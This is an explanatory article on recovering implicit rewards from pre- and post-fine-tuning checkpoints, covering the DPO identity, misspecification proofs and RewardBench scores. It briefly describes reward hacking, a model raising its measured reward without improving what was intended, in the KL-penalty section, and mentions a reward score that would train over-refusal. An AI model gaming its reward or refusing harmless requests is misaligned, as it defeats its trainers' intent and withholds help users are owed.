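# Extracting implicit reward functions from other people's fine-tuned models

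## How a reward can be read from two checkpoints

An implicit reward is a score for a language model's answers, computed from two saved versions of the model, or checkpoints, one from before a round of training and one from after. The score is positive for answers that training made more likely and negative for answers it made less likely. If the training met certain conditions, the scores match the reward the trainer used, up to a scale and an offset. Anyone can compute them from published checkpoints, even if the trainer never released the reward.

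People use such scores to rank candidate answers and to train other models to produce answers that score highly. Either way, they inherit what the original trainer rewarded, or a distorted copy of it, often without having seen the original reward. It therefore matters how closely the score tracks that reward, and some fairly short algebra is the place to start.

### Responses, preferences and the KL penalty

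A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y to a prompt x gives the probability of the whole response, written π(y|x), where π stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions. This product is tiny for any response of ordinary length, so people work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Anyone who has the model's weights can compute the log-probability of any text, including text the model would almost never write.

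Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual recipe. A developer first trains the model to imitate good answers. People then mark which of two answers from the model they prefer. A second model learns from these comparisons to score each answer, and reinforcement learning pushes the first model towards answers with high scores.

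To get from comparisons to numbers, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a hidden reward r and sets the chance that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ at

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of 0 between the rewards means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding 5 to both rewards doesn't change the chance.

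An explicit reward model is a language model with an extra output, usually one linear layer on top of its internal representation of the text, that gives each response a single number, the reward. Training adjusts the weights until these rewards fit the recorded preferences. An implicit reward model has no extra output. Its reward is calculated by taking the log-probability of the response under the fine-tuned model and subtracting its log-probability under the reference model, which should be the checkpoint from which fine-tuning started. This difference, the log-ratio, is usually multiplied by a constant β. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out that both kinds can be trained from the same language model, with the same data and loss, and differ only in how they compute the reward.

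Reinforcement learning against a learned reward has a well-known failure. The reward model is accurate on answers like those in its training data, and a model that chases high scores soon leaves that region. It may land on answers that score well and are no better than before, or worse. This is reward hacking: raising the measured reward without improving, or while worsening, what the trainer meant it to measure. The standard guard is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two probability distributions. It charges the model for moving its outputs away from those of the reference model, so that the trainer now maximises

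average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here β sets how strongly the training objective penalizes the model for moving away from its starting checkpoint. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety instead of letting the model collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The KL term is the log-ratio of a response, averaged over the responses that the new model writes, so the training objective already contains the log-ratio as a penalty weighed against reward.

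### The optimum and its inverse

To find the model that maximises this objective perfectly, we fix one prompt and let π be any probability distribution over responses.

Writing out the KL term turns the objective into the average, over responses drawn from π, of r(x,y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). Pull out a factor of −β, and the reward moves inside the logarithm:

−β · average of log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) ] ).

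This is nearly a KL divergence between π and the expression in square brackets, except that the bracketed values do not sum to one across responses. Call their sum Z(x), the partition function, and divide by it. The result is a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x).

The objective is now β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*), the form that *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) uses for its proof. The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so only π* maximizes the objective. The probability π* gives each response is its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

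This formula was already familiar in reinforcement learning before anyone applied it to preference data. Its inverse takes one more line. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).

The term with Z(x) looks like trouble, because computing it means summing over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry needs only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, rests on this cancellation. Rafailov and colleagues substituted the formula into the Bradley-Terry model and got a loss with no separate reward model in it:

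loss = −log σ( β · log-ratio of the preferred response − β · log-ratio of the rejected one ).

Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and does so more strongly for pairs that the current log-ratios rank in the wrong order. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so both responses can become less likely during training, as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls more.

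Extraction recovers a reward from a model that has already been trained, reversing DPO's path from preferences to a model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as using the DPO identity in the opposite direction. The method takes a checkpoint from after reinforcement learning and the one from before it, and treats the log-ratio of their probabilities as the reward that drove the change. It doesn't require collecting preferences or training a reward model, and scoring a response takes one pass through each of the two networks.

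### Three responses, worked through

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and β is 1. Multiplying each response's reference probability by e to the power of its reward gives 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478. Dividing these by their sum, 2.793, gives the fine-tuned probabilities.

| Response | Reference probability | Trainer's reward | Fine-tuned probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
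| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

Fine-tuning made C, originally the least likely response, the most likely. Someone who has only the two columns of probabilities can compute the last column, where the gaps from A to B and from B to C are both exactly 1, as in the rewards. Every value in that column is too low by 1.027, which is log Z, so B scores slightly below zero even though its reward was positive.

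### What the pair of checkpoints leaves open

The missing offset differs from prompt to prompt. The scale of the reward is also missing, because only the quotient r/β enters the formula. Rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 with β at 0.1 would have produced the same fine-tuned model as rewards of 0, 10 and 20 with β at 10. A large log-ratio may come from a strong reward or a weak penalty, and Feng and colleagues state that neither quantity can be recovered from the checkpoint pair. If the developer published β, the scale can be recovered, but the offset still cannot.

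Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who infer rewards from behaviour, face the same problem. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that whole families of rewards produce identical behaviour, and *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (2026) shows that fixing a reward's absolute level requires a separate calibration convention. Rafailov and colleagues proved a version of this result for DPO. They treat two rewards as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. For a given reference model and β, each family of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form β times a log-ratio. Extraction always returns that member, even if the trainer used a different one.

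Log-ratios for different prompts are not comparable. The offset β · log Z(x) is a kind of average of the rewards the reference model would have earned on the prompt, tilted towards the high ones, and a log-ratio measures how far a response's reward exceeds that average. For example, suppose β is 1 and the responses to one prompt have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The reference model already gave the best response a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, so training had little left to change, and the best response gets a log-ratio of only 0.162. On a second prompt, the rewards are 0, 0 and 1, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the best response gets 0.705. Pooling the two prompts and sorting by log-ratio would therefore put a response with a reward of 1 above a response with a reward of 2.

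A score of zero doesn't separate good responses from bad ones, either. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) note in *From r to Q* that the average log-ratio over responses drawn from the reference model equals minus a KL divergence, so it is negative whenever the two models differ. In the three-response example it is −0.327. A developer who gets mostly negative scores on a batch of the reference model's responses therefore can't infer anything about their quality from that.

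One way around both gaps is to compare only responses to the same prompt. In *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation*, Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026) sample a group of responses to each prompt, subtract the group's mean log-ratio to remove the offset, and divide by the standard deviation to remove the scale. However, the division gives a prompt whose responses have nearly equal log-ratios the same spread as a prompt where one response stands out. To avoid amplifying prompts where the log-ratio hardly distinguishes the responses, Shi and colleagues multiply the spread back in before they train on the signal.

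### The sum over tokens

Because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, the log-ratio is a sum over them:

log-ratio of y = sum over t of [ log π(yₜ | x and earlier tokens) − log π_ref(yₜ | x and earlier tokens) ].

The log-ratio gives every token its own score, and these scores add up exactly to the score of the response. This is one reason people want to extract rewards, since an ordinary reward comes only once, at the end of a response that may be thousands of tokens long. The log-ratio also scores the tokens that the model could have sampled at each step but didn't.

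What the token scores mean is less obvious. It is tempting to read each one as the trainer's reward for that token, but in most training runs the trainer gave no such thing. Rafailov and colleagues worked out the right reading in their 2024 paper. They treat the text so far as a situation and the next token as an action. In reinforcement learning the value V of a situation is the total future reward to expect from it, Q is the total to expect after a particular action, and the difference Q − V is the action's advantage. Here the expectations take the KL penalty into account. Their first result is that the raw scores a language model computes before turning them into probabilities, called logits, always form an optimal Q-function for some reward. The second concerns the log-ratio. At the optimum,

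β · log-ratio of a token = reward for that token + V(after the token) − V(before it).

That is an advantage, which measures how much the token improved the value of the response so far. When the advantages are summed over a response, the intermediate values cancel in pairs, leaving the total reward minus the value of the prompt alone, and that value is again β · log Z(x). *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derives an equivalent formula starting from step-by-step rewards.

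The three responses show how it works. Let A be a single token, and let B and C share a first token and differ in their second. The reference model gives the shared token a probability of 0.5, and training raises this to 0.821, a log-ratio of 0.496. The second token scores −0.523 if it completes B and 0.477 if it completes C, so the sums are −0.027 for B and 0.973 for C, as in the table. The shared token scores well, although the trainer never rewarded it, because it leads to both of the better responses. The token that completes B scores badly, although B is worth more than A, because the alternative at that point was C, which is worth more than B.

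Some evidence suggests that real models behave roughly like this. Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They then altered a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38 thousand to 250 thousand and the position from entry-level to management. The per-token scores singled out the wrong salary and position and stayed much the same elsewhere, even though training had only ever compared whole summaries. This is a hand-picked example, and Rafailov and colleagues call their evidence qualitative. *Se-DPO* (2026) adds a reason for caution, because it shows that which tokens look important depends on when training stopped. Over a DPO run, the ranking of tokens by the size of their implicit reward moved towards its final order, but the top fifth of tokens at earlier points overlapped only partly with the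 top fifth at the end.

### What has to be true of the training

The calculation gives a reward for any two models that share a vocabulary and give every response some probability, so it never fails visibly. With β set to 1, multiplying the reference probabilities by the exponential of the log-ratio returns the other model exactly. The log-ratio is therefore always *a* reward for which that model is the optimum, even if the two models have no common history. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning beyond Teacher* that the models can even differ in size, and that the log-ratio still captures a shift from one distribution to the other which can serve as a training signal. Whether it is the *trainer's* reward depends on facts about the training run that aren't visible in either checkpoint.

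Extracting the reward this way requires that the model was trained with a KL penalty of the right form. Without a penalty, the best model puts all its probability on the best response. In the example, C's probability would go to 1, giving a log-ratio of 1.609, and the log-ratios of A and B would both fall to minus infinity, however far apart their rewards were. Several reinforcement-learning checkpoints that people use for extraction were trained without a KL penalty.

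Even a run with a penalty may not produce the standard form. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, samples a group of responses per prompt and replaces each reward by its distance from the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, calculated the model this process converges to, leaving aside clipping, which limits the size of single updates. The final model multiplies each reference probability by a factor that rises with the response's standing in its group, but the factor is not the standard exp(r/β). This is partly because of the normalisation, which in groups of two, for instance, preserves only the order of the two rewards, and partly because GRPO's penalty acts at convergence like a KL divergence with its two arguments swapped. A log-ratio from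 such a model should therefore still rank responses correctly within a prompt, but the distances between them no longer correspond to those between the trainer's rewards. Vojnovic and Yun show that using the ordinary KL divergence and dropping the division by the standard deviation restores the standard form.

The training must also have reached the optimum. The derivation let π be any distribution, but a real network can represent only some of them, and this limit is provably enough to break the identity. Real runs also stop early, and a half-finished run may not have moved equally far towards its target on every response. With DPO, the log-ratio is by construction the fitted reward at every moment of training, but that reward may not fit the preferences behind the data. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, argue that the fitted reward is biased even in theory,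 because DPO learns from a fixed set of responses instead of the model's current ones, which moves its target away from the KL-penalised optimum.

Finally, the reference has to be the model that the penalty used, normally the true starting point. Using a substitute adds an extra term to the log-ratio, equal to the log-ratio between the true reference and the substitute. This term varies from response to response, so it does not cancel when responses are compared. Suppose someone scores the three responses against a model that gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The log-ratios are then 0.58, 0.38 and −0.28, which reverses the order of the rewards. In the original DPO experiments, Rafailov and colleagues had no suitable starting checkpoint for their dialogue task, so they made one by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on the preferred answers. They could do this because they were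 training a new model, but someone extracting a reward from a finished model cannot choose where it started.

### Three meanings of "faithful"

Researchers who say that an implicit reward works, or doesn't, are often talking about different properties. Giving those properties separate names removes much of the apparent disagreement.

*Recovery* means that, within each prompt, the gaps between log-ratios are proportional to the gaps between the trainer's rewards. The identity establishes this property. Testing it directly requires a model trained on a reward that the tester knows. Recovery does not show that the reward was good, because a perfect extraction also reproduces any flaws in the trainer's reward model, such as a bias toward long answers.

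*Ranking* means that the log-ratio puts the better of two unseen responses first. Razin and colleagues measure it as accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, with ties counting half. A score can rank perfectly even if the gaps between its values are all wrong. The standard of comparison also differs, since "better" here is decided by a person or a checker of final answers, whose judgement can disagree with what the trainer rewarded. For each group of responses to a maths problem, Shi and colleagues compute the correlation between the log-ratio and the results of an automatic checker. Their method allows for a negative correlation, in which case it pushes the model being trained away from responses with high log-ratios.

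The most demanding property is *robustness to optimisation*, which means that a model actually gets better when it trains on the score or searches for responses that maximise it. Ranking accuracy on a fixed test set cannot establish this, because optimising for the score will produce responses unlike those in the test set and will favour responses that the score rates too highly.

The summarisation model of Rafailov and colleagues gave an early sign of the difference. They used beam search, which keeps several partial responses alive at once and returns the one the model gives the highest overall probability. By the identity, this means searching for a response that combines high reward with high probability under the reference model. With five beams, GPT-4 chose the model's summaries over human-preferred ones 10 to 15% more often. With more beams, the summaries became very long and won less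 often, even though GPT-4 is known to favour length. Only the amount of search had changed, not the reward. Feng and colleagues met a similar problem in training. Across their runs, a higher average log-ratio did not reliably go with higher accuracy on competition maths problems.

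## Proofs that a DPO-trained model can miss the reward behind its data

DPO ought to make a reward easiest to extract, because its loss fits the log-ratio itself to people's preferences. Theorists have found two ways this can fail, even with unlimited data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that a real network may be unable to express the reward behind the data, and that its closest approximation can rank the best response last. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that even the ideal trained model can prefer the response people reject, if the starting model favored that response strongly enough. The first problem is worse for someone extracting a reward, while the second mostly harms people who use the trained model to write answers.

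Both papers compare DPO with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older recipe with an explicit reward model and a KL penalty.

### The rewards a network can express

We can picture a reward as a point in a space with one dimension per prompt-response pair. A network has far fewer weights than there are pairs. As the weights vary, the log-ratios trace out a surface with at most as many dimensions as there are weights, so most points in the space lie off it. Statisticians call an estimation method misspecified when the truth isn't among the answers it can return.

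Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO, run to its minimum, ends at the point on the surface closest to the true reward. The distance is

sum over pairs of responses: (number of comparisons) × KL( true preference chances ‖ chances implied by the log-ratios ).

If the true reward lies on the surface, the distance can reach zero and it doesn't matter how often each pair is compared. Otherwise, the fit has to be wrong somewhere, and it will be closer for pairs that occur often in the data at the expense of rare ones.

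The example has one prompt and three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single weight, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference model has θ at 0, so all three are equally likely. With β at 1, the implicit rewards are θ, −θ and 0, plus a shared offset. Response 3 therefore always scores between the other two, but the true reward puts response 1 in the middle, so no value of θ gives the right order.

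| Comparisons of 1–2, 2–3 and 1–3 | θ after DPO | Probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 | Average true reward | Order by log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (reference model) | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | – |
| 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 | 2, 3, 1 |
| 5, 5, 50 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.895 | 1, 3, 2 |

In the last row, most of the data compares response 1 with response 3. People prefer response 1, so training raises θ, which is possible only by making response 2 less likely. Response 2, the best response, becomes the least likely, and the model's average reward falls below its level before training. More data in the same proportions wouldn't help, because the loss would still have its minimum at the same θ.

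Suppose someone downloads both trained models and extracts their rewards. One reward ranks response 2 first and the other ranks it last, even though the same preferences, starting model and training method produced both models. Neither checkpoint contains the counts that explain the difference. In a talk on this work, *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan (2025) presents such failures as hard to anticipate because they depend on the preference data.

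### A repair that leaves part of the reward behind

Gopalan and colleagues also worked out what ideal RLHF would do with the same limited network, assuming β is large enough to keep the model close to its start. Many rewards then lead to the same best model. Two rewards are in the same family if no small change to the weights could gain anything from the difference between them. The best model's log-ratio is approximately the smallest reward in the family that leads to that model, with size weighted by the reference model's probabilities. So even after perfect reinforcement learning, the log-ratio leaves out any part of the reward that the network couldn't optimize.

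The paper's fix, AuxDPO, gives every response in the training data its own adjustable offset, which the loss adds to the implicit reward. A penalty restricts the offsets to differences that small weight changes couldn't exploit. The offsets can then absorb the part of the reward that the network can't express, leaving the weights free to move towards the RLHF solution. With the lopsided counts of 5, 5 and 50, AuxDPO reaches a θ of −0.50 and an average reward of 1.20.

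AuxDPO gets only the top response right here, although Gopalan and colleagues write that it keeps the correct order. Its probabilities for responses 1, 2 and 3 are 0.19, 0.51 and 0.30, so response 3 still ranks above response 1, as it must whenever this model puts response 2 first. Getting the top response right is most of what matters for a model that will write answers. But a person extracting the reward still gets a wrong order, because the missing part is in the offsets, which are used during training and aren't part of the finished network.

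The repair, AuxDPO, outperformed DPO on real models. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a large set of preference comparisons, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on questions from the exam itself, the gap was smaller, with 46.6% for DPO and 52.0% for AuxDPO. AuxDPO also had a clear advantage when they trained only the last layer or a small add-on to it, where the theory predicts the most trouble for DPO. But these tests score the model's answers and probabilities, so they don't show whether the log-ratio has become a better reward.

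### When the ideal model prefers the wrong response

Yang and colleagues start from the reference model's preferences. Call the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one the model's margin, and let Δr be the true reward gap between them. By the identity behind DPO, the KL-penalised optimum has

optimal margin = reference margin + Δr/β.

The optimal model prefers the response that people prefer only if this is positive:

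reference margin > −Δr/β.

If the reward gap is 1 and β is 0.5, training can add 2 to the margin. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.3. Its margin is −1.10, so the optimal margin is 0.90, and the trained model writes the preferred response about 2.5 times as often as the rejected one. If the probabilities are instead 0.02 and 0.4, the reference margin is −3.00 and the optimal margin is −1.00. The trained model still writes the rejected response 2.7 times as often as the preferred one, because reversing the order would increase the KL penalty by more than it would increase the reward.

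Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF share an objective if and only if the condition holds for every pair in the data. But the reward gap extracted from the log-ratio is correct even in the failing example, where the model prefers the wrong response. In both examples, the margin has grown by 2, and multiplying by β gives 1, the true reward gap. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that DPO's algebra holds whichever response the optimal model prefers.

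The "if and only if" is also doubtful. To show that DPO and RLHF differ when the condition fails, Yang and colleagues widen the margin beyond the RLHF optimum and observe that the DPO loss falls. But their loss counts each pair as labelled one way only, so a wider margin always lowers the loss, whether or not the condition holds. If the data contain both labels in their true proportions, here 73% to 27%, the loss is lowest exactly at the RLHF optimum, again whether or not the condition holds. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) had already proved in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that with true proportions the two methods share an optimum, even where the reference model ranks the pair wrongly.

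For extracting rewards, how people labelled the pairs matters more than the condition does. Chen and colleagues note that most datasets either have a single rater or publish only the majority's choice. When every pair is labelled in only one direction, the loss puts no limit on the log-ratio gap, so the gap's size partly reflects how long training ran. A network that can't memorise every pair will average over similar ones, which partly recovers the proportion of people who prefer each response, but you can't tell how much from a finished checkpoint.

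The condition still matters to anyone who wants the model itself to prefer good answers. DPO can reduce the weight on a pair while the model still prefers the wrong response, a problem that Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*. In their example, β is 1, the reference model's margin is −3 and training has raised the model's margin to −1. The model still prefers the wrong response, but the pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. The log-ratio already favours the right response by 2. A log-ratio can therefore favour answers its own model seldom writes, so a model's outputs are a poor guide to its extracted reward.

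Such pairs are common. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violated the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β at 0.1. I would not take this to mean that the model has bad judgement on nearly half the pairs.

Most of the variation in the reference margins, which had a standard deviation of 47, comes from something other than reward. A margin sums over every token, so a longer response usually gets a lower probability however good it is. The measured reward gaps averaged only 0.02, which under Bradley-Terry would mean that people preferred the better response just 50.5% of the time. The rewards were probably on a different scale from the one the formula needs, but even a gap of 1 would add only 10 to the margin, much less than the standard deviation.

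### Repairs that distort the log-ratio

Yang and colleagues propose a fix called Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which changes DPO to require a wider margin, especially on pairs to which the reference model assigns low probability. On AlpacaEval 2, where a stronger model judges the answers, CPO had a length-corrected win rate of 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO. The difference was larger when they first degraded the reference model by training it on rejected responses. DPO then scored between 15% and 17%, and CPO between 24% and 28%.

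Yuan and colleagues propose a simpler method, which treats any negative reference margin as zero. In a run with otherwise identical settings, their model beat the DPO model in 55.9% of direct comparisons. The share of pairs that the model's own probabilities ranked correctly rose from 55.9% to 60.4%.

With either change, the log-ratio no longer recovers the reward. At CPO's optimum, the implicit reward gap equals the true gap plus the extra margin, which differs from pair to pair. With Yuan and colleagues' rule, the failing example above would give an implicit gap of 2.5 instead of 1, because training also has to cancel the reference model's margin of −3. Someone who mistakes such a checkpoint for an ordinary DPO model would interpret the reference model's errors as strong rewards for the opposite behaviour.

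### How far the theorems reach

The proof that DPO finds the nearest expressible reward holds for any β, but it assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and perfect optimisation. Much of the remaining theory, including the guarantee for AuxDPO, also needs β to be large enough that the model barely changes during training. Yuan and colleagues chose β for ordinary DPO from two small values, 0.01 and 0.1. A model with one weight is also far simpler than a language model.

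Large networks may avoid the problem on their own training data. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion weights, while the UltraFeedback set that Yuan and colleagues used has about 61,000 pairs. With every weight free to change, such a model could plausibly fit almost any reward on those pairs. Yang and colleagues assume something close to this in their proofs, where they expect large networks to have only a small error. But fitting the training pairs doesn't determine the score of a new response, which has a count of zero in the distance formula. That score depends on how the network generalises, which matters because people extract rewards in order to judge new responses.

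Chen and colleagues calculated how often a perfectly trained model would give the preferred response the higher probability, and compared this with the results of four public models of up to 8 billion parameters. The models fell 19 to 59 percentage points short of the median ideal figure. This gap can't be attributed to misspecification alone, because unfinished training and unfamiliar data would have the same effect. It was also measured on the models' own probabilities, not their log-ratios.

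Explicit reward models also have limits. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that RLHF does at least as well as DPO when only the trained model is too limited, and that DPO does at least as well as RLHF when only the reward model is. If both models are limited in the same way, the two methods perform equally well. They also found a disadvantage of DPO unrelated to model capacity, which is that an explicit reward model can learn from far fewer comparisons when the true reward depends on only a few of many features. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) adds that DPO's loss of reward grows in proportion to the degree of misspecification, so when misspecification is very small, sampling and optimisation errors may matter more.

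An approximate implicit reward is often enough for choosing the best of several answers. Two responses stay in the right order as long as the error in their gap is smaller than the gap itself, so a moderately wrong reward would confuse close calls but get the obvious ones right. It is reasonable to rely on this when the true reward lies near the surface of expressible ones, but the theorems don't establish how near it lies for any particular model. In the three-response example, the lopsided data reversed even responses 2 and 3, which had the widest true gap, one on which people would agree 88% of the time. Whether a given checkpoint is good enough therefore has to be measured, using responses whose order is already known.

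## Public DPO models scored as reward models

We can test a checkpoint's implicit reward by scoring pairs of answers whose correct order is already known. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024) did this for dozens of published chat models, most of them trained with DPO, and ran explicit reward models on the same pairs. Most of the DPO models did well on ordinary chat answers and less well on harder material. Their accuracy also depended heavily on the reference model, and dropped to about chance when a similar but wrong one was used.

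### The benchmark and its results

Each item in RewardBench is a prompt with two answers, one of which is verifiably better, for example because the other contains a bug. A model is correct if it scores the better answer higher, so guessing yields 50%. The Chat section (358 pairs) mostly pairs answers from strong models with answers from weak ones. Chat Hard (456 pairs) includes well-written answers to a slightly different question than the prompt asks. Safety (740 pairs) tests whether a model prefers refusals of dangerous requests and answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous. Reasoning (1,431 pairs) pairs correct code and maths with versions that contain errors. A fifth section, Prior Sets, takes about 17,200 pairs from older preference datasets and counts half as much as each of the others.

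For a DPO model, Lambert and colleagues computed the log-ratio for each answer and checked which was larger. They didn't need β or the offset log Z(x), because the benchmark tests only how the answers rank.

The DPO models included Zephyr from Hugging Face, Qwen1.5 Chat from Alibaba, StableLM from Stability AI, and Tülu 2 and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), where most of the benchmark's creators worked. The table gives accuracy in percent for seven of the DPO models and for two explicit reward models.

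| Model | Score | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (8B) | explicit | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| Starling-RM (34B) | explicit | 96.9 | 57.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 71.4 |
| StableLM 2 Chat (12B) | log-ratio | 96.6 | 55.5 | 82.6 | 89.4 | 48.4 |
| Tülu 2 DPO (70B) | log-ratio | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Mixtral Instruct (8x7B) | log-ratio | 95.0 | 64.0 | 73.4 | 78.7 | 50.3 |
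| SOLAR Instruct (10.7B) | log-ratio | 81.6 | 68.6 | 85.5 | 72.5 | 49.5 |
| Zephyr beta (7B) | log-ratio | 95.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 77.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen1.5 Chat (14B) | log-ratio | 57.3 | 70.2 | 76.3 | 89.6 | 41.2 |
| OLMo Instruct (7B) | log-ratio | 89.7 | 50.7 | 62.3 | 71.7 | 51.7 |

Explicit reward models took the first seven places among open models. This is weak evidence about which kind of reward is better, because the models also differ in size, training data and starting point. For example, ArmoRM started from Llama 3, while Tülu 2 started from the older Llama 2.

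The DPO models did worst on Prior Sets, where they scored around 50% while the best explicit models scored above 70%. Some explicit models had an advantage there because their developers had trained them on other parts of the same datasets. The Starling models had no such advantage and still did far better than the DPO models. Lambert and colleagues did not explain the gap.

Zephyr alpha and Zephyr beta provide some evidence that the log-ratio reflects what the trainer rewarded. The two models differ only in how their developers filtered the preference data, with refusals removed for beta. Alpha scored 74.3% on Safety, and beta scored 61.0%.

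The Safety section includes XSTest, which contains both prompts that a model should refuse and harmless prompts with alarming words. The Qwen1.5 14B log-ratio was higher for the refusal on 80.5% of the prompts that should be refused, but higher for the helpful answer on only 41.6% of the harmless ones. A model trained on this score would probably learn to refuse too much. A Zephyr model built on Google's Gemma had the opposite problem, with 51.3% and 92.4%. Tülu 2 70B did well on both, with 85.7% and 90.4%.

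### Later benchmarks

These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so their scores are mostly of historical interest. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the test. Most items now have one right answer and three wrong ones, and about 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions people had asked chatbots. Scores fell by about 20 points on average, partly because random guessing now scores only 25%.

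Implicit rewards now get little attention. The 21 top models that Malik and colleagues list for RewardBench 2 are all explicit reward models or language models prompted to act as judges. The benchmark's format still allows scoring by log-ratios, since every comparison is between answers to the same prompt. The project's software still supported them in mid-2025, according to a copy of its instructions on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source code. It had one script for DPO models, for which the user names a reference model, and another for RewardBench 2.

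Malik and colleagues used a DPO checkpoint differently, as the starting point for training an explicit reward model. That model scored 68.7%, compared with 68.2% for one trained from the pre-DPO checkpoint.

Malik and colleagues also tested whether a high benchmark score predicts usefulness. Across 113 reward models, the score correlated strongly (0.87) with how well each model picked the best of 16 answers. It predicted reinforcement learning results much less well. Reward models that started from a different checkpoint than the model being trained often failed to improve it, even when they scored near the top of the benchmark. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a good reward model instead of reusing its checkpoint. Their reward models were explicit, so reference mismatch can't have caused these failures, but anyone who trains on a public log-ratio should expect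 ranking accuracy to be just as incomplete a guide to the results.

A few evaluations still include DPO models. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined 26 reward models. Two of them, Tülu 2 13B and SOLAR, had implicit rewards.

### Scoring against the wrong reference

Reference mismatch means computing the log-ratio against some model π′ other than the true reference π_ref. The resulting score splits into two parts:

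log(π / π′) = log(π / π_ref) + log(π_ref / π′).

The first part is the log-ratio we want. The second part compares the true reference with the substitute, so fine-tuning doesn't affect it, but it varies from answer to answer.

The three responses in the original example have fine-tuned probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. Suppose we score them against a model that gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

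| Response | Reward | True log-ratio | Added by the wrong reference | Score against the wrong reference | Score with no reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.03 | 1.61 | 0.58 | −1.72 |
| B | 1 | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −1.23 |
| C | 2 | 0.97 | −1.10 | −0.13 | −0.64 |

The wrong reference model reverses the ranking. C is the best response, but the substitute already assigned it a high probability, so its probability of 0.529 after training looks like a decrease. Training appears to have raised A's probability because the substitute assigned A a low one.

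Lambert and colleagues scored public DPO models using a similar but different base model as the reference, and accuracy fell to roughly the random baseline. For example, the true log-ratio might favour the better answer by 2, while the wrong reference adds a normally distributed error with mean zero to this gap. The better answer then wins 84% of the time if the error's standard deviation is 2, but 54% of the time if it is 20. Errors much larger than the true gap are plausible because small disagreements between two base models can add up over several hundred tokens, while DPO training is designed to keep a model close to its reference.

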